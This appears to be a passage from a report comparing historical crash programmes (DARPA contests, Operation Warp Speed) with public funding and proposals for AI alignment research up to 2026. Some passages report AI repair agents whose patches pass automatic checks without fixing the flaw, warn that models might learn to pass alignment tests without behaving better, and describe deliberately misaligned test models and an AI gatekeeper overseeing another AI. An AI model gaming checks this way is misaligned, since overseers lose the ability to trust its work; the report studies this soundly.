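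Entry also has to be affordable. A Moon landing would have made a poor contest in 1961 because hardly anyone could have paid for an attempt. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each at the start, and finalists received free computing. Three practice rounds before the scored final exposed faults in both the finalists' systems and the organisers'.

The hardest condition to meet is that the task must represent the real goal. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had improved the company's predictions of film ratings by 10 per cent, but it never used the full winning method because the extra accuracy was not worth the engineering work.

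Entrants can exploit a gap between the score and the goal without breaking any rules. In the desert races, DARPA released the route two hours before the start, and Carnegie Mellon's team used that time to plan the drive in detail with maps and satellite images. An army vehicle in unfamiliar country might not have that advantage. For the Urban Challenge, DARPA released each vehicle's list of destinations only a few minutes before the vehicle set off.

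DARPA also corrected the scoring of its cyber contest between rounds. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had found the flaw itself, which penalised systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

Automatic checks could establish that a patched program ran, passed its tests and no longer crashed, but not that the repair was right. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI repair agents and had people review the patches that passed. About 38 per cent of one agent's passing patches were wrong, and 46 per cent of the other's. For example, an agent might limit the number of times an endless loop repeated without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Diecks reports that in a separate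 review of 630 AI-written patches, 20 to 40 per cent were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

The best contest systems did better than the simple agents. Zhang and colleagues put patch accuracy at 84 per cent for Team Atlanta and 79 per cent for Trail of Bits, but two other finalists scored below a third. A contest in alignment could reward the same kind of superficial repair if a model learned to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. Human review helps, but the reviewers needed two person-weeks to check 110 patches, which is manageable after a final but too slow for a contest that scores entries as they arrive.

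## Operation Warp Speed, 2020 to 2021

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines and mass-produce them. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses and a first delivery by January 2021. Nurses gave the first American injections outside a trial on 14 December, eleven months after Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years.

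Operation Warp Speed is the clearest success among the defensive crash programmes, although large quantities of vaccine came later than promised. Officials had spoken of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), and Americans had received 300 million by June.

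### Paying to overlap the steps

A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time. It tests a candidate in the laboratory and in animals, runs three rounds of human trials, asks the regulator for approval, and moves to full production near the end. Each round of trials costs more than the last, so the company waits for good results before it commits more money. Under Warp Speed the government carried most of the financial risk, which let companies start later steps before they had finished earlier ones. The health and defence departments ran the programme together and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

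The managers wanted candidates with good early data that could enter a large trial by November 2020, from companies that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They publicly backed six, two on each of three platforms. A platform is a general method of showing the immune system part of a virus, which developers can adapt to a new disease:

- Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions, wrapped in fat, that make the body's own cells produce a viral protein.
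- Viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to deliver the instructions.
- Protein vaccines contain the finished protein, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) distinguishes "push" funding, which pays for research and trials whatever the result, from "pull" funding, which rewards a result, as a prize does. Warp Speed's main form of pull funding was the advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a stated number of doses at a set price. In July 2020, for example, the government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech for $1.95 billion, payable only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, allowed their use. Pfizer took no push funding from Warp Speed, while the other companies received both kinds.

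Economists usually recommend that a buyer commit to buying from any company whose product meets a specification, so that the buyer does not have to predict which product will succeed. Warp Speed instead made a separate deal with each company. It had to choose candidates in advance, but it could also pay for their trials and factories, and the deals put the United States near the front of the queue for doses.

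By January 2021 five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production, though only two had permission to supply the public. If a vaccine candidate failed, the government would have paid for doses that nobody could use. Army engineers oversaw building work at vaccine plants, and officials used emergency powers to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. Some delays remained, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week.

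The companies also shortened the gaps between trials. One reviewed its second-round data in three weeks, which might normally have taken six months. At least half of the six companies began human trials before they had finished certain animal studies. They relied on data from other vaccines on the same platform or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. But all six gathered safety results from a small group of volunteers before they gave the vaccine to thousands.

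### A test set in advance

The FDA helped plan the programme but kept the decision on whether to authorise each vaccine. In June 2020 it announced that a vaccine would have to cut cases of Covid-19 by at least 50 per cent in a placebo-controlled trial. In October it added that companies must follow volunteers for a median of at least two months after the last dose. This second standard made it practically impossible to authorise a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The White House delayed the standard, but the FDA still published it.

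The trials were simple. Investigators gave volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo at random, without telling them or their doctors which, and then counted confirmed cases of the disease. If the two groups are the same size,

efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group).

Pfizer's trial had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. The result left little room for dispute. It also came quickly, because cases accumulated fast as the epidemic worsened.

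| Vaccine | Platform | Volunteers in main trial | Efficacy | American authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | About 44,000 | 95% | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | About 30,000 | 94% | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | About 44,000 | 67% | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | About 32,000 | 74% | None |
| Novavax | Protein | About 30,000 | 90% | 13 July 2022 |
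| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | About 10,000 | 58% | None |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the later trials faced newer variants of the virus.

The slower candidates ran into different problems. The FDA stopped AstraZeneca's American trial for more than six weeks to investigate a volunteer's illness. The company also made its results harder to interpret by pooling trials from Britain and Brazil in which some volunteers had received a half dose because of a measuring error. The half-dose group did better, for reasons that were unclear. Sanofi and GSK's first version produced too weak an immune response in older people. Novavax had good trial results by June 2021 but struggled to show it could make the vaccine consistently. The managers had considered a fourth platform, which uses a live virus that still multiplies. Merck developed two such vaccines and dropped both in January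 2021 after weak results.

Of the three platforms, only protein vaccines already had a record of licensed products, and they were the last to arrive. If the managers had funded only the platform that looked like the safest choice, Americans would probably have waited much longer for a vaccine.

The programme ran some risk of capture because its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had been a senior executive at GSK and a director of Moderna. He sold his Moderna shares but kept his GSK ones, and because he worked as a contractor, the disclosure rules for federal officials did not apply to him. Gross and Sampat found it hard to reconstruct how the programme set priorities. But blinded trials, a published threshold and an outside regulator left Slaoui little room to make a favoured vaccine look better than it was, and GSK's candidate finished last.

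### What researchers already had

Scientists knew which part of the virus to target before the pandemic began. Research on SARS and MERS, which are caused by related viruses, had pointed to the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter human cells. In 2017 a group of American researchers published a small change to the protein that holds it in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had found in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it caused less inflammation. Moderna was already working with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and the two settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. They injected their first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

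The earlier research mattered at least as much as the choice of platform. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, tested an mRNA vaccine without Karikó and Weissman's alteration on about 40,000 people, and its efficacy was only 48 per cent. The vaccine was also given at a lower dose and tested against more variants, so the lack of the alteration may not fully explain the low efficacy.

Alignment researchers have no agreed target comparable to the spike protein, which is a problem for anyone who wants a "Warp Speed" for AI.

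The programme's share of the credit is harder to determine. Pfizer finished first and paid for its own development, with some help for BioNTech from the German government, so its vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time without Warp Speed. The programme deserves more credit for Moderna's vaccine, since the government paid for much of the development and NIH helped to run the trials, and for how quickly both companies increased production. Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented also vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated at least 14 million worldwide in the first year, while John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024.

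The programme was cheap even if it saved only a little time. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion by the end of 2021. Avoiding a thousandth of that loss would have covered the programme's $13 billion cost.

### Why treatments did less well

Drugs for people who were already ill made slower progress. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that President Trump had praised. It withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug probably did not work. In August the agency authorised plasma from recovered patients, and its commissioner had to apologise for greatly overstating the benefit when he announced it. Remdesivir shortened some hospital stays but had no clear effect on deaths. An effective pill, Paxlovid, arrived only in December 2021.

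Money is part of the explanation, since about three quarters of the spending by Warp Speed's main funding agency went to vaccines. Treatment trials were also badly organised. Investigators ran many separate trials of hydroxychloroquine and competed for the same limited supply of patients. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reviewed almost 2,900 groups of patients in treatment trials and found that only about 5 per cent belonged to a randomised trial large enough to produce useful results.

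Britain did better with one large, simple trial called RECOVERY, which compared several treatments in ordinary hospitals. By June 2020 it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. NIH set up a body to coordinate American trials, but Gross and Sampat found that nobody had the job of looking for gaps and duplication across the whole effort, a job the medical committee had done in the Second World War.

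The science behind the drugs was also less ready. Antiviral drugs help most in the first few days of illness, while dexamethasone calms the immune system and helps only later, in severe cases. Better coordination would have shown sooner which drugs didn't work, but it could not have produced Paxlovid on demand.

### The arithmetic of parallel paths

Warp Speed backed several vaccines for the same reason that the Manhattan Project backed rival routes to the bomb. Suppose each of n approaches works with probability p, and the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Each approach fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

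1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.2, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 20 per cent with one approach, 59 per cent with four (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83 per cent with eight (1 − 0.8⁸). Each extra approach adds less than the one before.

Real approaches are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared problem will make them all fail, and that each has a 40 per cent chance of working otherwise. A single approach still has a 20 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.4), but the chance that at least one of n succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ).

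| Approaches | Chance of at least one success if independent | With a 50% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% |

The last column cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many approaches there are. Going from four approaches to eight adds 24 percentage points if they are independent, but less than 6 if they share the problem.

All six Warp Speed vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, so they would have failed together if the spike had been the wrong target. It was the right target, and five of the six reached at least 67 per cent efficacy. Using three platforms protected the programme against problems limited to one platform, such as a side effect peculiar to mRNA, and having two companies on each platform protected it against bad management or a broken factory at one of them.

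Even that protection was incomplete, because AstraZeneca and Janssen both used a plant in Baltimore owned by Emergent BioSolutions. In early 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses.

Several economists wanted the government to back more vaccine candidates, and the arithmetic supports their case. Warp Speed spent roughly $2 billion per vaccine, so four more would have cost about $9 billion, while the pandemic was costing hundreds of billions of dollars a month. Even a 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting a working vaccine could have been worth the price. But a candidate aimed at a different part of the virus might have raised that chance more than another one aimed at the spike. Similarly, if every alignment method depended on the same test and AI models learned to recognise it,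 funding more methods would help very little.

### Four trade-offs

Gross and Sampat compare the pandemic response with the American research effort in the Second World War and identify four choices a government has to make in a crisis.

One question is whether officials or scientists should set the priorities. Scientists usually know best what is feasible, so NIH mostly lets them propose their own projects. In a crisis, a central office may know more about what users need and what the supply chain can handle, such as whether clinics have freezers cold enough for a vaccine. The wartime research office (OSRD) and Warp Speed both set priorities from the top. But in the pandemic nobody had the job of commissioning research on masks or school closures, as OSRD had commissioned research on the armed forces' problems.

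The government also has to choose between giving the money to a few leading institutions and spreading it around. A small elite will probably do better work on average, but a wider group is more likely to include somebody with an outstanding idea. Spreading the money makes most sense when many people are capable of the work, the problem divides into separate parts, and good results are easy to recognise. Alignment research seems to meet the second condition much better than the third.

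Patents create a conflict between encouraging companies to take part and getting the product to everyone quickly. Activists wanted Warp Speed's contracts to guarantee wide access. Officials replied that they had not paid for Pfizer's inventions, so had no rights to them. Moderna and AstraZeneca promised not to enforce their patents during the pandemic, yet few other companies started making copies. This suggests that a lack of manufacturing know-how was a bigger obstacle than the patents, although competitors may also have doubted that they could earn a profit before the promises ran out.

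The last trade-off is that other research suffers as people and money move to the crisis. One study found about 5 per cent fewer new drug trials for other diseases. That loss was modest in 2020, but it would grow if a programme lasted for decades.

The choice of agency also mattered. NIH was much larger, but most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies. BARDA's Covid-19 contracts had reached $26.5 billion by April 2021, compared with about $4 billion in NIH grants. Gross and Sampat suspect that older agencies with fixed routines, such as peer review, find it harder to change direction, though they caution that politics may have played a part.

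### Distrust, variants and the cuts

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would take a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May 2020 to 51 per cent in September, when many people feared that politicians would rush it. The share rose to 60 per cent in November, after the first trial results.

Officials then claimed more than the trials had shown. The main trials counted people who fell ill, so they could not establish how well the vaccines prevented transmission. In March 2021 the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suggested that vaccinated people did not carry the virus, and the agency had to qualify her statement within days.

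The Omicron variant, which spread around the world from November 2021, made such claims look much worse. Vaccinated people caught it easily, although the vaccines still gave good protection against severe illness. Manufacturers kept up with the virus fairly well and had an updated mRNA vaccine on the market by September 2022, but the public had lost interest or confidence. By the following May, only about 17 per cent of Americans had taken the updated vaccine, compared with 81 per cent who had received at least one dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

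President Trump had called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025), but his second-term health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., turned against them. On 5 August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. HHS let a few late-stage contracts finish, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA.

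The evidence does not support Kennedy's stated reason, which was that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. The Covid-19 vaccines lost much of their ability to prevent infection, but the updated versions still reduced serious illness. For flu, *New kind of flu shot is on the way* (Neergaard, 2026) reported that in a Moderna trial of 40,000 people, those who received the company's mRNA vaccine had 27 per cent fewer cases than those who received an ordinary flu vaccine.

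The handling of that vaccine, mFlusiva, also shows how far a regulator's independence depends on the people in charge. Early in 2026 a senior FDA official blocked Moderna's application. The agency reversed the decision within days, after the company objected in public, and in June its outside advisers voted unanimously in favour. The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the cuts. Jeff Coller, an RNA scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's stance (*The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*).

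Approval was also not enough to bring the vaccine into routine use. Williams (2026) reported in *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine* that the CDC had still not recommended mFlusiva as of late September. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the agency's whole process for recommending vaccines had stalled.

In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*, the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez warned that the federal government might no longer be a reliable driver of medical innovation. This could weaken the next crash programme, because an advance purchase commitment works only if companies believe the government will still want the product when it is ready.

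## Proposals and public money for AI alignment, 2023 to 2026

No government has started a crash programme on alignment. Several people have proposed one, naming it after famous state programmes, and others have used the same names for projects that would mainly build more powerful AI. Governments instead fund alignment research through small grant programmes and offices, which together cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

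### Proposals to make AI safer

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the best-known early proposal in May 2023. His Manhattan Project for AI safety would have five jobs:

- bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- build government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
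- make the companies collaborate on alignment research, and train and test their riskiest models in those data centres;
- let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models;
- provide computing for the government's own AI models.

Companies could freely continue low-risk work, which included almost every existing product. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. They could do the most dangerous work only in the government's data centres.

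Hammond's project would also build powerful AI. He wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models much larger than any company would pay for. The highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost at the time was $200 million. Researchers could then see dangerous abilities years before they reached the market. The researchers would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, which Hammond thought too risky for a private company.

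One objection to Hammond's project is that the government would be creating the danger it wanted to study. Hammond accepted that risk because he preferred to discover a dangerous model under controlled conditions, where the result might justify shutting the project down. But the Manhattan Project had no agreed condition for stopping, and Hammond's project would need a written one before training its first model.

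Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, keeps the two aims further apart. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argues that governments should prevent companies from building AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, mainly by limiting the computing power that any one system can use. His Apollo project would develop powerful AI tools that people can control. The plan would fund safety without a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it depends on the limits holding. If a rival ignored them, the controllable tools would have to compete with more capable systems that nobody could control.

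In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers the genome project to nuclear weapons as a guide to using a revolutionary technology for public benefit. The project's American funders reserved 3 to 5 per cent of the money for research on its ethical, legal and social consequences, a rule that would be easy to copy.

### Proposals to build more powerful AI

In 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China instead recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons). It also asked Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority. A few months later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

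In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) replied that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI and provoke a dangerous race with China. They proposed an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, with seven aims: spreading AI through the economy, developing useful civilian applications, funding neglected technical approaches, researching safety and security, collecting data, producing more electricity, and negotiating with China.

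Safety is only one of the plan's seven aims, and Chessen and Martell do not say how much of the money it would get. They write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output a year, or $100 billion today. That is close to each programme's share in its most expensive year, but Apollo averaged only about 0.2 per cent from 1960 to 1973. The plan also lacks Apollo's single fixed goal, so its managers could always point to whichever aim was going well.

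The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye prefers the vaccine programme as a model. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he suggests that the government set objectives and tests for an AI researcher that could do ten years of AI research in one. The government would also fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the work from spies. Laye is "certain" that this could succeed within a year. He cites a workshop of forecasters and policy experts who were sceptical that the government could run such a project directly, because most of the talent is in a few private companies.

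Laye's plan copies Operation Warp Speed's contracts and coordination, but not its outside regulator. The plan's tests would establish whether the AI researcher was capable, but a separate body would have to judge its safety.

Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that affects millions of people. But a bomb does its damage directly, whereas a released AI model may do harm later, through the many people who use it. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with such threats. Her argument is strong against a race to build AGI but weaker against funding alignment research, which can be worthwhile even if AI is nothing like a bomb.

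### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The closest thing so far to a crash programme on alignment was private. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale. To check its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them.

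In December 2023 the team published an experiment on how people might supervise AI that is more capable than they are. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. On language tasks, with some changes to the training method, GPT-4 did much better than the smaller model and roughly matched GPT-3.5. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 still lost some of its ability, and the method worked less well on other tasks. A small model's mistakes may also differ from the mistakes people would make when supervising a superhuman system.

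Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the team began. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for the team was hard to enforce because the company had not published a yearly amount or a schedule. The promise also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. The team no longer exists, and its four-year deadline falls in July 2027.

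A government could put the amount and dates of its funding in a public budget or a contract. That would make a broken promise easier to see, but it would not prevent one. Some vaccine developers had contracts for mRNA work and still lost them in 2025.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, runs the largest public fund specifically for alignment research. It launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

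By the time of the awards, early in 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was about £450,000. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
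- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Funding all 101 shortlisted projects at the average grant would have cost about £45 million. The institute could therefore probably have spent two thirds more without looking for new applicants, although some of the extra projects would have been weaker. The applications are not evidence that researchers could have used £1 billion well.

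The Alignment Project is only partly publicly funded. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2025) announced that Canada would contribute up to $1 million for Canadian researchers and that Amazon would offer up to £5 million in computing credits.

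OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money does not influence which projects the fund chooses. OpenAI says it is giving because nobody knows which approaches will last, so the field needs outside work that does not rely on the companies' assumptions. That is a sound case for funding several approaches at once. But OpenAI also expects AI companies to do most of the research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. A £1 million grant is far too small to train a frontier model, so many outside researchers will depend on the companies for access to one.

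When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it promised to open a second round that summer. But according to its publication *The Alignment Project*, it is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. A gap between rounds makes it harder for a university group to keep its staff, especially when AI companies can hire them.

### Safeguarded AI

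Britain's other large programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled on DARPA. ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, gave the programme £59 million, starting in 2024. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check another AI's actions before they were carried out.

The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. It then searches for a proof that the proposed action keeps the chance of harm below a set limit. The proof is only as reliable as the model, a difficulty David Parnas also described for missile-defence software. The method is therefore more promising for a well-understood system such as a grid than for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

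ARIA had planned to spend £18 million of the money on a new machine-learning laboratory. It dropped the laboratory in late 2025 because commercial models were improving quickly at the mathematical work, and concentrated on tools for writing and checking mathematical guarantees. This ability to change course is a strength of the ARPA model, since a committee bound to the original plan might have built the laboratory anyway.

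### American money for testing and research

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American office for testing frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, reports that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that AI money was for CAISI, which is at most about half a per cent of NIST's budget. CAISI mostly works on testing and standards rather than research on how to train AI to behave well.

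Congress is considering an increase. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on how many technical experts the office could hire. MeriTalk reported that a broader draft bill from the same month included the $100 million figure for 2027 to 2029. If Congress passes either bill, it will still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

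The same committee voted 29 to 0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power and data. It could help alignment researchers run larger experiments, but they would share it with every other kind of AI researcher.

DARPA has several projects close to alignment. One, AI Quantified, looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work and when it will fail. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a new DARPA programme on interpretability (working out how a model produces its output), control and resistance to attack, but attached no money to it. DARPA does not list alignment separately in its budget, so its total alignment spending is hard to estimate.

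The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $10.9 million in October 2023 for research on AI systems with safety guarantees, with help from the charity Open Philanthropy. Its grants have since become less dependable. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that lawmakers asked the White House about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. A proposed rule would also let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research the government funds.

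### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI. It had no set budget until July 2026, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on it. That is 500 times the most that CAISI could receive for 2026.

The White House listed research awards, other funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities as uses for the $5 billion. It did not list alignment or AI safety, or reserve a share for either, so none of the money is identifiable as alignment funding yet. Some projects may still improve reliability, because scientists need results they can trust.

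If the government copied the Human Genome Project's rule and reserved 3 to 5 per cent of the $5 billion for safety research, that research would get $150 million to $250 million. But much of the $5 billion may not be new money. Kovac reports that it will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research spending will fall in 2027.

### New bills and the Super Intelligence Force

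By December 2026 members of Congress had written three major bills on frontier AI. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models became more capable.
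- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models, as the MONITOR Act would, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

Research funding does not seem to be a major part of any of these proposals. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any in their comparison. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) covers the SAFE AI Act's safety plans, incident reports, fines and emergency powers, but does not mention research funding.

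The bills could still lead to more private spending on alignment. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, which would give them a reason to pay for better methods. Required standards could work a little like the vaccine regulator's 50 per cent threshold, by setting a target that companies must meet, but only if someone could write a meaningful test for alignment. Most of the Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

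The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, does not appear to be a research funder either. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him describing its job as coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. Jay Clayton leads the four-member team, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This might create a market for auditing, but auditors can only use the tests that researchers have developed.

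### How the sums compare

The table below gives the costs of the historical programmes in 2025 dollars, adjusted using American consumer prices. The choice of price index matters for the older programmes. Hammond gives the Manhattan Project's cost as $24 billion in 2023 dollars, but adjusting by consumer prices gives about $33 billion. The Planetary Society's figure of $309 billion for Apollo uses an index of NASA's own costs, which have risen faster than consumer prices.

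Safeguarded AI, the NSF awards, CAISI and the British fund would have spent less than $80 million a year between them, even if they had all spent their money at the same time. Apollo spent that much in under two days. Even Strategic Computing, a fairly small programme, spent more than three times as much each year. The $80 million excludes the British institute's own staff, DARPA's projects and AI companies' own research, but even a public total several times larger would be tiny compared with Apollo's budget.

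The most useful comparison may be with the fission research that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded before the Army took over. It cost about $125 million a year in today's money, not much more than governments now spend on alignment. If alignment is still at that stage, an Apollo-sized budget would be premature, though spending several times the present amount might not be.

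| Programme | Period | Total, 2025 dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD's fission research | 1940–1943 | $370 million | $125 million |
| All OSRD research | 1940–1945 | $9.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | $35 billion | $10 billion |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $250 billion | $18 billion |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1984–1993 | $78 billion | $8 billion |
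| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $2.6 billion | $260 million |
| Operation Warp Speed | May–December 2020 | $16 billion committed | $16 billion in eight months |
| AI Cyber Challenge, prizes only | 2023–2025 | $30 million | $15 million |
| Genesis Mission (AI for science) | Not announced | $5 billion | Unknown |
| UK Alignment Project | First round, 2025–2026 | $36 million | $36 million at most |
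| Safeguarded AI | From 2024, assuming four years | $79 million | $20 million |
| NSF safety awards | October 2023 | $12 million | $12 million at most |
| CAISI | 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| CAISI under the 2026 proposals | From 2027 | Depends on the bill | $20 million to $100 million |

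## Whether alignment can be given a goal and a test

The scientists who studied fission before the Army took over could describe the result they wanted, an explosive chain reaction, and nobody would have argued about whether they had achieved one. The goal of "an AI system that does what people intend" does not specify which people, in what circumstances, or how often the system may fail, so supporters and opponents of a programme could argue for years about whether it had succeeded.

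A programme could instead adopt a narrower goal that outsiders can check, such as finding faults that researchers have planted in a model. But such a goal may be easy to check only because it leaves out whatever makes alignment hard.

### Signs that a problem is ready

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how to tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close enough for a Manhattan Project to reach it. They call the last stretch before such a goal a "runway", when researchers have the main theory and a large sum of money can buy rapid progress. A government that starts too early mostly wastes its money. They think the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its economic output on nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into tasks such as separating uranium or shaping explosives.

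They use "surface area" to mean how easily many people can work on a problem at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of insights, each dependent on the last, so extra researchers have little to do. As the theory improves, the problem divides into parts and its surface area grows.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field has reached its runway. They wrote about building AGI, but the signs can be applied to alignment too.

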